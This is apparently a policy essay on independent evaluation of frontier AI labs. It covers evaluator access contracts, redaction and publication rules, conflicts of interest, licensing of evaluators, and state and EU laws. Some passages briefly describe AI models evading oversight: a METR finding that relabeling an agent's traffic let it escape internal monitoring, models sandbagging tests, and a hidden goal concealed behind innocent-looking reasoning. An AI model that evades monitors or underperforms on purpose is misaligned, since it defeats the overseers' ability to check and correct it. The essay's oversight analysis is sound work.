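Lab A may be able to block phishing tasks without threatening anyone. Say the other directors think the tasks are worth $1 million a year to the public, but see a 25% chance that Lab A will withdraw its $6 million if they approve them. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so they vote no. The board's decision is unanimous and breaks no rules, even though the labs have only a third of the seats.

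A longer notice period or a levy would reduce this pressure, but neither would give evaluators access to a model that a lab withholds. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, control of models, data and logs lets frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public learns. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Lab E could cancel the test of its own model even if it had no director on the board.

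Board seats don't guarantee independent members control either. In the government institutes' joint test of AI agents, Kenya contributed tasks but Singapore ran them. An independent majority on the cyber board would be in a similar position if it could approve tasks but had no model to run them on.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public institute could negotiate access for outside evaluators. A lab that wanted to punish an evaluator for a harsh report would then have to explain itself to the government. This is worth trying, but the institute would need something to bargain with, and the US institute's agreements with labs are voluntary.

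The labs want a say in the rules, so the nonprofit could let a lab vote for directors only after it signs a contract to supply its models before release, and suspend that vote if the lab withholds a model. Lab E might accept these terms if its customers ask for a valid score. If they don't, it can ignore the board, and only a law could make it take the test.

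## Setting the terms of access, publication and conflicts of interest

A contract that obliges Lab E to supply its model before release could still achieve almost nothing, because Lab E could hand over the model on a Friday, release it on the Monday and forbid the evaluator to publish its findings. Real labs promise little more in their safety policies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, quotes policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible", which leaves each lab to decide what is appropriate or feasible.

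The pledges of September 2026 went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues don't describe it as ongoing. Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, each lab and its evaluator have to settle both questions in their contract.

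### What the first two embedded assessments allowed

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it escape monitoring entirely. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators in labs is worth the trouble.

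The second assessment, at OpenAI in July and August, was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research were investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI first agreed to two days on site, then allowed two more visits, for six days in total. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR still published a detailed report in late August, so OpenAI didn't use this right to suppress the investigation, though it could have removed a great deal.

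Both assessments were useful but depended on the lab's goodwill at almost every step. A better contract would require the lab to provide some of the cooperation it gave voluntarily.

### Eight clauses, weak and strong

The weak wordings below are invented, but several resemble terms that labs have used.

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording | What the stronger wording costs the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
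| Scope | "The evaluator will test the released model." | "The evaluator will assess cyber risk from any model the lab trains or uses." | Outsiders learn about unannounced models |
| Depth of access | "The lab will provide appropriate access." | "The evaluator gets the same access as the lab's own risk-assessment staff. The lab must give written reasons for any refusal." | Supervision, and a record of every refusal |
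| Length of access | "Testing will last up to five business days." | "Testing will last at least 20 business days before release, and access to internal systems will be continuous." | Possible launch delays, and staff time all year |
| Changes to the plan | "Both parties must agree to any change." | "The evaluator may change its tests within the agreed scope after telling the lab." | Less predictable demands on staff and computers |
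| Review for secrets | "The lab may remove confidential information." | "The lab has ten business days to propose redactions on listed grounds." | Lawyers' time, and some risk of missing a secret |
| Publication | "The lab must approve any publication." | "The evaluator may publish its conclusions without the lab's approval." | Bad publicity, and possible evidence for lawsuits |
| Termination | "Either party may end this agreement at any time." | "The lab may end access early only for a serious security breach. The evaluator may still publish its findings." | The lab may have to keep hosting a critic |
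| Protection for staff | "Employees must follow company policy when talking to the evaluator." | "Employees may answer questions within the agreed scope. The lab will not punish them for doing so in good faith." | Disciplining a real leaker takes longer |

The scope should cover more than the finished model because training can hide problems as well as create them. Apollo Research has warned that a model's tendency to pursue a secret goal can grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its reasoning innocently. An evaluator would have to examine versions saved at different points in training to notice this. The scope should also name the harm, such as criminals breaking into computers, rather than list techniques, because a list could omit a technique such as phishing that the harm would cover. Naming the harm adds almost no burden for the lab.

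A log of requests would help with both scope and depth. In Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access, neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. If the contract had required a written reason for every refusal, Apollo could have counted the refusals and an outsider could have judged the reasons. Charnock and colleagues would make access to relevant information the default, so the lab would have to justify any refusal.

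Shallow access can leave an evaluator unable to interpret its own results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, quotes a description of METR's early test of OpenAI's o3 model as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels indicating how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company. Only a Level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out a Level 3 or 4 audit. Stating the audit's level in the contract would make it harder for a lab to advertise a shallow test as a deep one.

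Continuous access is the most expensive of these terms. Charnock and colleagues think the speed of AI progress already justifies it, and they point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Two evaluators at each of the five labs in the invented example would cost $3 million a year at $300,000 each, nearly a third of the cost of the cyber test. Evaluators who share an office with lab staff for years tend to become friends with them, so colleagues based elsewhere should check their findings from time to time. Where continuous access is too expensive, evaluators should at least state in their report when its findings expire, for example when the lab gives its agents new tools.

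Evaluators need the right to change the plan because they don't know in advance what they will find. If the lab has to approve every change, it can stop an evaluator from following a lead. But an evaluator with no limits could take up the lab's engineers' time for months. A reasonable compromise is to let the evaluator use a fifth of its time and computing budget as it likes. The contract could also allow a couple of unannounced checks a year, although the lab might have to interrupt a training run for one.

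Termination terms are easy to overlook. If Lab A can end the agreement at any time, it can do so the day after it reads an unfavorable draft. If the evaluator's notes exist only on Lab A's laptops, as security rules may require, the evaluator then loses its evidence along with its access. A third party should therefore hold a sealed copy of the notes. Lab A could still suspend access on the day it suspected a leak, as long as someone outside the company quickly reviewed its reasons.

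### Protecting employees who talk to evaluators

Even with all these rights, an evaluator needs the lab's employees to explain what it is looking at, and those employees need to know what they may say. The dismissals at OpenAI around the start of October 2026 show how badly this can go wrong, whichever account of them is correct.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents'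 reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited its policies on sensitive information without giving details. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that, according to OpenAI, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, which included continued work with outside researchers.

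Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator may break a secrecy rule by doing so, particularly if nobody has told him what he may share. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, which suggests he had to decide for himself what was sensitive.

A contract can make this less likely by naming the employees who deal with the evaluator, listing the kinds of information they may share and giving them a logged channel for sharing it. Before dismissing one of them over something he told the evaluator, the lab should have to show the evidence to someone outside the company. It could still suspend his access immediately, which would stop any leak, so the main cost of waiting would be a few weeks of his salary. Charnock and colleagues also want such agreements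 to preserve employees' and evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers.

Employees may still fear being identified. If the evaluator interviews only the two engineers who know about a flaw, their manager will easily guess who reported it. The evaluator could instead interview 20 people, including some who know nothing about the flaw, which would take perhaps 20 hours of staff time. No manager should attend the interviews. Even so, employees may move sensitive discussions to places where the evaluator can't see them.

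### Conflicts of interest

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's general standard for outside evaluations, requires adequate access and analytic autonomy, which means that evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Evaluators must also disclose the conditions they worked under. Their pay can't depend on the results, and people who own equity in the lab have to recuse themselves. A common minimum also helps evaluators bargain, because a lab that dislikes one evaluator's terms will get the same ones from any other that has adopted the standard. But the lab can still hire a firm that hasn't adopted it.

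The Forum's September 2026 letter, which rules out other significant business with a lab, also says embedded evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture on the same day. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR, by contrast, planned to use its own funding. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other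 AI developers.

The letter allows direct payment, but its ban on other significant business is harder to satisfy. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, helps companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to large customers. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient, and Accenture also has a reputation to protect. But if Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly over five years, it will put $200 million a year into this work, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August, so the best-funded embedded evaluator could be the one with the closest business ties to the lab.

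*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. A public register would make the disclosures easier to check, because a reader could compare one evaluator's ties across several reports. The rules could work like this for the cyber test:

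| Tie to a lab | Rule |
|---|---|
| Shares in the lab | Sell them, or stay off all work on that lab |
| A recent job at the lab | Stay off all work on that lab for a year |
| A job offer from the lab | Report it the same day and step aside |
| A partner or close friend at the lab | Enter it in the register and stay off that lab's assessment |
| Other services sold to the lab | Stop selling them, or don't evaluate that lab |

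The two engineers on loan from Lab A, who own shares in it, maintain the test's servers and don't write reports. The first rule should still apply to them, since anyone who runs the servers may be able to read the secret tasks.

Financial auditing shows why the last rule matters. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. A softer limit set as a share of the evaluator's revenue would do little to restrain a large firm, since one percent of Accenture's revenue is about $700 million a year.

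Strict rules can also leave nobody to do the work. A former Lab B engineer who has to wait a year before assessing Lab B can still assess the other four labs, so the evaluator loses little from that rule. A ban on joining any lab for a year after leaving the evaluator is much harder on staff, because most other jobs in their field are at labs. Charnock and colleagues worry about recruitment for this reason and think excluding everyone with a past connection to a lab would be impractical. The evaluator could pay departing staff for part of the year, or limit the ban to labs they had recently assessed.

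### What the labs may keep secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything an evaluator sees because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A court may also be able to force the disclosure of documents that a lab has shared with an evaluator.

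These are good reasons to limit copies and technical details, but much weaker reasons to withhold a conclusion. A hacker learns little from a report that Lab A's monitoring missed 40% of simulated attacks, but learns exactly what he needs if the evaluator publishes the setting that turns the monitoring off. Embedding evaluators in the lab also helps with security, because they can read sensitive records on the lab's machines without taking them away.

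Labs have the least reason to release unfavorable findings, which are the ones the public most needs. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and repeat it where feasible. Labs can help by reporting their own problems, although they choose what goes into those reports. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on concerning model behavior and released the first six, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.

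Readers of outside reports often can't tell what is missing either. METR's Frontier Risk Report says that some supporting context was removed without marking each omission. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, but it didn't assess whether the exclusions were appropriate. METR was candid about these limits, but a reader still can't tell whether the missing material matters.

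Some agreements might include an exit clause, which lets a lab block the report but still requires an announcement that the assessment took place. Suppose 300 of 1,000 assessments are unfavorable to the labs, and the labs block half of those reports, plus 5% of the 700 favorable ones because those few contain real secrets. Of the 815 published reports, only 18% are unfavorable, compared with 30% of all the assessments. But 81% of the blocked reports are unfavorable, so a reader who knows that a report was blocked can guess that it was unfavorable. An exit clause therefore protects a lab's reputation less than it seems to, while still hiding what went wrong. If the lab could also conceal the assessment, readers would not know that there was a report to block.

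### A publication rule with an outside arbiter

Amodei has proposed letting a lab redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The lab couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The list is sensible, but almost any bad finding is commercially sensitive in that it could cost the lab sales. The contract should limit that category to information a competitor could use to copy the lab's work.

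Somebody also has to decide whether a passage really belongs in one of the four categories. If the lab decides, it can stretch them. If the evaluator decides, it may publish a secret whose importance it doesn't understand. An outside arbiter could settle disputes on a fixed timetable, counted in business days:

1. On day 0 the evaluator sends its full draft to the lab, including the lab's board.
2. By day 10 the lab corrects factual errors and marks each passage that it wants removed, with a reason from the list. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator can publish.
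3. By day 15 the evaluator accepts each redaction, rewrites the passage or disputes the redaction.
4. By day 25 the arbiter rules on the disputed passages. The arbiter can remove or delay a detail, but can't change a conclusion.
5. On day 30 the evaluator publishes the report, with the number of redactions and a statement of whether they affect its conclusions.

For up to 90 days, a report could leave out details of a flaw that the lab hasn't fixed, with one extension if the arbiter agrees. Software companies and security researchers have long used similar delays. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, so a withheld detail would usually appear by about the time of the next report.

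If the evaluator found that Lab A's monitoring missed 40% of simulated attacks, Lab A might ask to remove both the figure and the name of the faulty setting as security-sensitive. The arbiter would probably keep the figure in the report and delay naming the setting. Lab A's customers could then ask what it was doing about the problem, while attackers would still have to find the setting themselves. If the danger were too urgent for a 30-day wait, the evaluator would need a quicker way to alert the lab's board or, in the worst cases, the government.

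The arbiter should have security clearance, a fixed term and no financial tie to either side. Quarterly reports on five labs would mean 20 cases a year. If each case took three days at $5,000 a day, the arbiter would cost $300,000 a year, or 3% of the cyber test's budget. The lab also has to trust one more person with its secrets. An arbiter who often hears from labs about the dangers of publication may come to favor secrecy, so publishing how often each side won each year would help.

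Labs may refuse such a clause while evaluation is voluntary. But a lab that wants customers to believe its reports has some reason to accept it, since a report the lab could have rewritten isn't very convincing evidence of safety.

### Putting the terms in the report

Even a strong contract is of little use to readers who don't know what it says. Audit cards, the disclosure template described earlier, would let them see the conditions behind a score. One for Lab A's cyber test might look like this:

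| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | A nonprofit that gets 60% of its money from Lab A |
| Scope | Network intrusion and malware; phishing not tested |
| Methods | 200 secret tasks, three runs, average score reported |
| Resources and access | 12 of the agreed 20 days; no access to the model's reasoning |
| Integrity of the process | Two engineers recused; 12 redactions proposed and 8 accepted |
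| Review | A second evaluator repeated a fifth of the runs |

An official could see from the card in a minute that nobody had tested phishing and that Lab A had cut the evaluation short. The card takes an afternoon to fill in and discloses no secrets. But its accuracy depends on the person who fills it in, so an inspector should occasionally check it against the contract and the server logs.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

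Contracts protect only the evaluators a lab agrees to admit. Other researchers can test public models without asking, but the lab's terms of service may forbid such testing. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported that over 100 experts signed an open letter in March 2024 saying that AI companies' terms were holding back independent safety research. Many speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* wanted "safe harbors" for outside evaluators.

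A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow set rules, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Software security already has a version of the legal promise. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency told federal agencies to treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorized.

Uninvited researchers are valuable because they choose their own questions. If Lab A's agreement with an embedded evaluator leaves out phishing, a university team can still test Lab A's public model for phishing risks and publish the result. The team can't replace the embedded evaluator because it can't see unreleased models or internal systems, but it also has no contract that Lab A could narrow or end.

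To a lab, a researcher who asks a model for a convincing phishing email looks exactly like a criminal who does the same, so a blanket promise of protection would give criminals an excuse. Labs could ask researchers to register an account in advance, test only on people who have consented, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also make protection conditional on following good practice. Registration shouldn't require the lab to approve the research question, because the lab could then turn away the phishing team.

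## Licensing and inspecting evaluators, and checking the overseers

A reader of an audit card has to trust that the evaluator filled it in honestly and did the work properly. An oversight body could check both. It would decide who can work as an evaluator, inspect a sample of finished evaluations and penalize bad work. It wouldn't run evaluations itself, because it would then have to inspect its own work. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that create parts of such a body, though neither state has to approve an evaluator before late 2027.

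### From designation to appeal

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar and colleagues divide the work so that nobody checks rules they make or apply. Lawmakers would decide which risks call for an evaluation, a standards body would write the methods, evaluators would apply them, and the oversight body would check the evaluators. Regulators, courts and insurers would then decide what to do, using the evaluators' reports as evidence.

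An evaluator would first apply for designation, which is permission to do a defined kind of work. The nonprofit that runs the cyber test in the invented example might qualify to test hacking ability but not knowledge of biological weapons. If it lacked a skill, it could hire a specialist but would remain responsible for the result. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator show its quality controls through written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations, without needing a compliance department.

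Paperwork is weak evidence of skill, so Kalkar and colleagues also want proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, preferably hidden among ordinary cases. For the cyber test, the oversight body could train a model to fail hacking tasks on purpose and send it to the evaluator as if it came from a lab. An evaluator that gave the model a low score without noticing anything odd would need better methods.

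Inspectors would examine some of the evaluator's finished evaluations, choosing some at random, some because a mistake would be especially dangerous, and some because of a credible complaint. Without random selection, an evaluator could guess which reports nobody would inspect. Inspectors would judge each evaluation they examine to be accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient.

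Suppose the evaluator reports a score of 33% for Lab A's model, the average of three runs. An inspector reads the server logs and finds two more runs, both of which scored 43%. The average of all five is 37%, which is above the 35% threshold for extra safeguards. The evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and should have to notify everyone who received the old score. For a minor fault, such as a missing date, the evaluator would just get a deadline to fix it.

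New assignments would pause after serious or repeated faults while the oversight body decided whether to revoke the evaluator's designation. A pause or revocation could leave five labs without a cyber test, so someone should line up a replacement evaluator in advance. Inspectors shouldn't mark an evaluator down for reporting that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues count that as a valid result, because otherwise a lab could get a pass by withholding information.

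Their design is less complete on appeals. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and a panel of other evaluators would examine disputed findings, but both deal with conflicts between an evaluator and a company. An evaluator that loses its license needs a way to appeal the oversight body's decision. People who had no part in the inspection should decide the appeal by a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and the suspension should stay in force until they do.

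### Whether inspections improved financial audits

Kalkar and colleagues compare this sampling to that of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

Some countries long refused to admit PCAOB inspectors, so researchers could compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) makes this comparison among foreign auditors of US-listed companies. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticized more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm charged higher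 fees and reported more control problems at clients whose accounts were wrong.

Both studies rely on indirect measures of quality, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. But their findings agree, and auditors probably behave at least somewhat differently when nobody is checking.

Inspection hasn't eliminated bad audits. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Customers also don't see all the findings, because the law keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

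The worst failure of US audit inspections came from leaks. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then improved the files for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An oversight body for AI should therefore choose its sample after the evaluator has sealed its records, and shouldn't let inspectors go straight to work for the firms they inspected.

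### How many reports to inspect

Suppose a false pass earns an evaluator $1 million in repeat business from the lab, and losing its license would cost it $10 million in future work. Cheating loses money on average only if the chance of detection is above 10%. Inspectors will miss some of the bad reports they examine. If they catch half, they must inspect more than 20% of all reports, because 20% × 50% = 10%.

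Inspectors must examine a share of reports greater than g / (d × L), where g is the gain and L is the loss, as in the earlier calculation about funders, and d is the share of bad reports that inspectors recognize when they examine them. They would need to examine at least five of the 20 quarterly reports written each year on the five labs. With the $500,000 budget suggested earlier, the inspector could spend $100,000 on each of the five.

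| Situation | Share of reports to inspect |
|---|---|
| Inspectors recognize half of bad reports, and every proven case ends in revocation | More than 20% |
| Inspectors recognize only a quarter | More than 40% |
| Inspectors recognize half, but half of proven cases end in revocation | More than 40% |
| Inspectors recognize half, but one in ten proven cases ends in revocation | Even 100% isn't enough |

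The case in the last row is a danger for AI, because an official who revokes the license of the only organization that can run the cyber test also loses the test, and that organization knows it. A smaller penalty that officials will use may work better. If every proven false pass cost the evaluator $4 million in repayments and suspended work, inspecting more than half of the reports would be enough to deter false passes.

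Inspections also need to happen quickly, because an evaluator can lose its license only once. Suppose inspectors wait until the end of the year and then examine a quarter of the reports. An evaluator that falsified ten reports has gained $10 million and faces a 74% chance of losing its license, so it comes out $2.6 million ahead on average. If inspectors instead finish with each report before the evaluator issues the next one, the evaluator risks its whole license each time for only $1 million.

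### What US laws require

Most of the 2026 laws either provide for approving evaluators or require labs to hire them, but not both. California and Connecticut will approve evaluators but don't require labs to hire them. Illinois requires large labs to hire an auditor but doesn't put anyone in charge of approving auditors.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September, though some reports said it had failed. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Some online summaries still describe older drafts. The one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) mentions a new state commission, but the final text below it gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

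That agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO can charge market rates to the lab it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also report every year on relevant changes in its funding. But the law creates no program for inspecting finished evaluations, so the agency might learn of a bad one only from a complaint.

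LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill that might have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits. The final law dropped that liability shield, and an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A lab can show the audit to a jury, but the jury can ignore it.

From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company during its audit, and they must list any material gaps in their access. Anyone can report misconduct. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give it written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. An earlier draft banned auditors from joining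 a company for a year after auditing it, but the final text leaves that out.

Registration may be expensive. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a small nonprofit.

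#### Illinois

Of these state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), pass a conflict-of-interest screening. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, those with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

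This audit examines the company and doesn't retest its model. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities. If Lab A's framework requires extra safeguards only above 45% on the cyber test, the auditor checks whether Lab A followed that rule, even if 35% would be a wiser threshold. Labs also release new models about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' count, so six might appear between annual audits.

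The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines deployment to exclude giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation. A lab can therefore share an unreleased model with a tester without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

#### Connecticut and other proposals

Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five IVOs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measurements, and the state approves or rejects the application. Kalkar and colleagues incorrectly describe the state as setting the risk standards. The Act's approach allows experiments, but it gives an IVO a reason to propose targets that its future customers can easily meet.

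The state's consumer protection commissioner can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if its process is misleading, or if a serious flaw in its methods leads to a model it verified causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. A company can use a verification as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless it acted recklessly or misled the IVO. It cannot use the verification as evidence in a case brought by the state.

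Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require assessments every six months by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over willful misconduct. Careless evaluators would then face less legal risk, so inspectors would have to do more.

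### The White House accord and the European rules

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies still choose their auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue IVOs. The accord is still better than nothing, because it gives investors and journalists a promise to hold the companies to.

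The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the safety duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose the greatest risks, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The company picks the evaluator, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

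The code also comes closest to protecting a shared test set. After releasing a model, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to it, and can't train models on those evaluators' questions without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

| Law or agreement | Must a lab be assessed? | Who approves the evaluator? | Effect on shared test sets |
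|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | No | A state agency | Applicants must list their benchmarks |
| California, AB 1405 | No | A state agency keeps a register | None directly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | None directly |
| Connecticut pilot | No | A state department | Applicants propose measurements and targets |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The Department of Commerce | A federal institute would write evaluation frameworks |
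| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The lab, under the code's criteria | Limits training on evaluators' questions |

None of these rules covers who funds open safety research or how a funder chooses projects. They also barely cover who owns a secret test, who can change it or how often a lab can take it. A licensed evaluator could still use a test from which Lab A had removed the phishing tasks. California's agency could narrow this gap by asking applicants who pays for each benchmark on their list, who can change it and what evidence shows that it measures what they claim.

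Licensing would work poorly for open research, because researchers who needed official permission would have to please the licensing body as well as their funders. California's register apparently doesn't create this problem, since it covers only audits for compliance with state law. A university team that decided on its own to test whether Lab A's public model helps with phishing wouldn't have to register.

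### Competing private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The appeal is speed, since a government agency may take years to write a rule for a technology that changes every few months.

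*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A lab that joined and met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several such bodies because nobody knows yet which approach works best. He would also have them oversee the whole company, partly because labs update their models so often that a rule about one model soon goes out of date. Ball may have had considerable influence on California's law, since he was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs and that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source.

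Labs may choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies, especially if a certificate protects them from lawsuits. States could also end up competing. Connecticut's review of its pilot must recommend how states could recognize each other's schemes, and if states do this, an evaluator could get approved in the least demanding one.

Supporters reply that the government licenses the verifiers and can close a lenient one. That works only if the government can tell which ones are lenient. For common harms such as fraud, it could compare the losses of different verifiers' clients, but disasters are too rare for that comparison to work. If each of five labs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster every year, the chance of even one during Connecticut's three-and-a-half-year pilot is less than 2%. Officials would have to inspect the verifiers' methods instead.

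Another reply is to pay verifiers differently. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models a regulatory market and warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior, because companies would adapt to the checks and regulators would have little reason to develop better ones. It proposes paying every regulator by default and withholding the money from any that missed something it should have caught. This again requires someone to discover what the regulator missed.

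Competition among verifiers is safer if the labs don't choose which one gets the work. Under a levy, a fund administrator could assign the work and favor verifiers that did well in inspections. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the inspectors, which would help only if the inspectors were competent and independent.

### Who checks the oversight body

Industry can capture an oversight body partly because the labs employ so many of the experts. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency can consult consumer and labor groups "as appropriate", but they have no guaranteed place. The engineers may well give honest advice, but the working groups would not have to include anyone who represents the hospitals that hackers attack.

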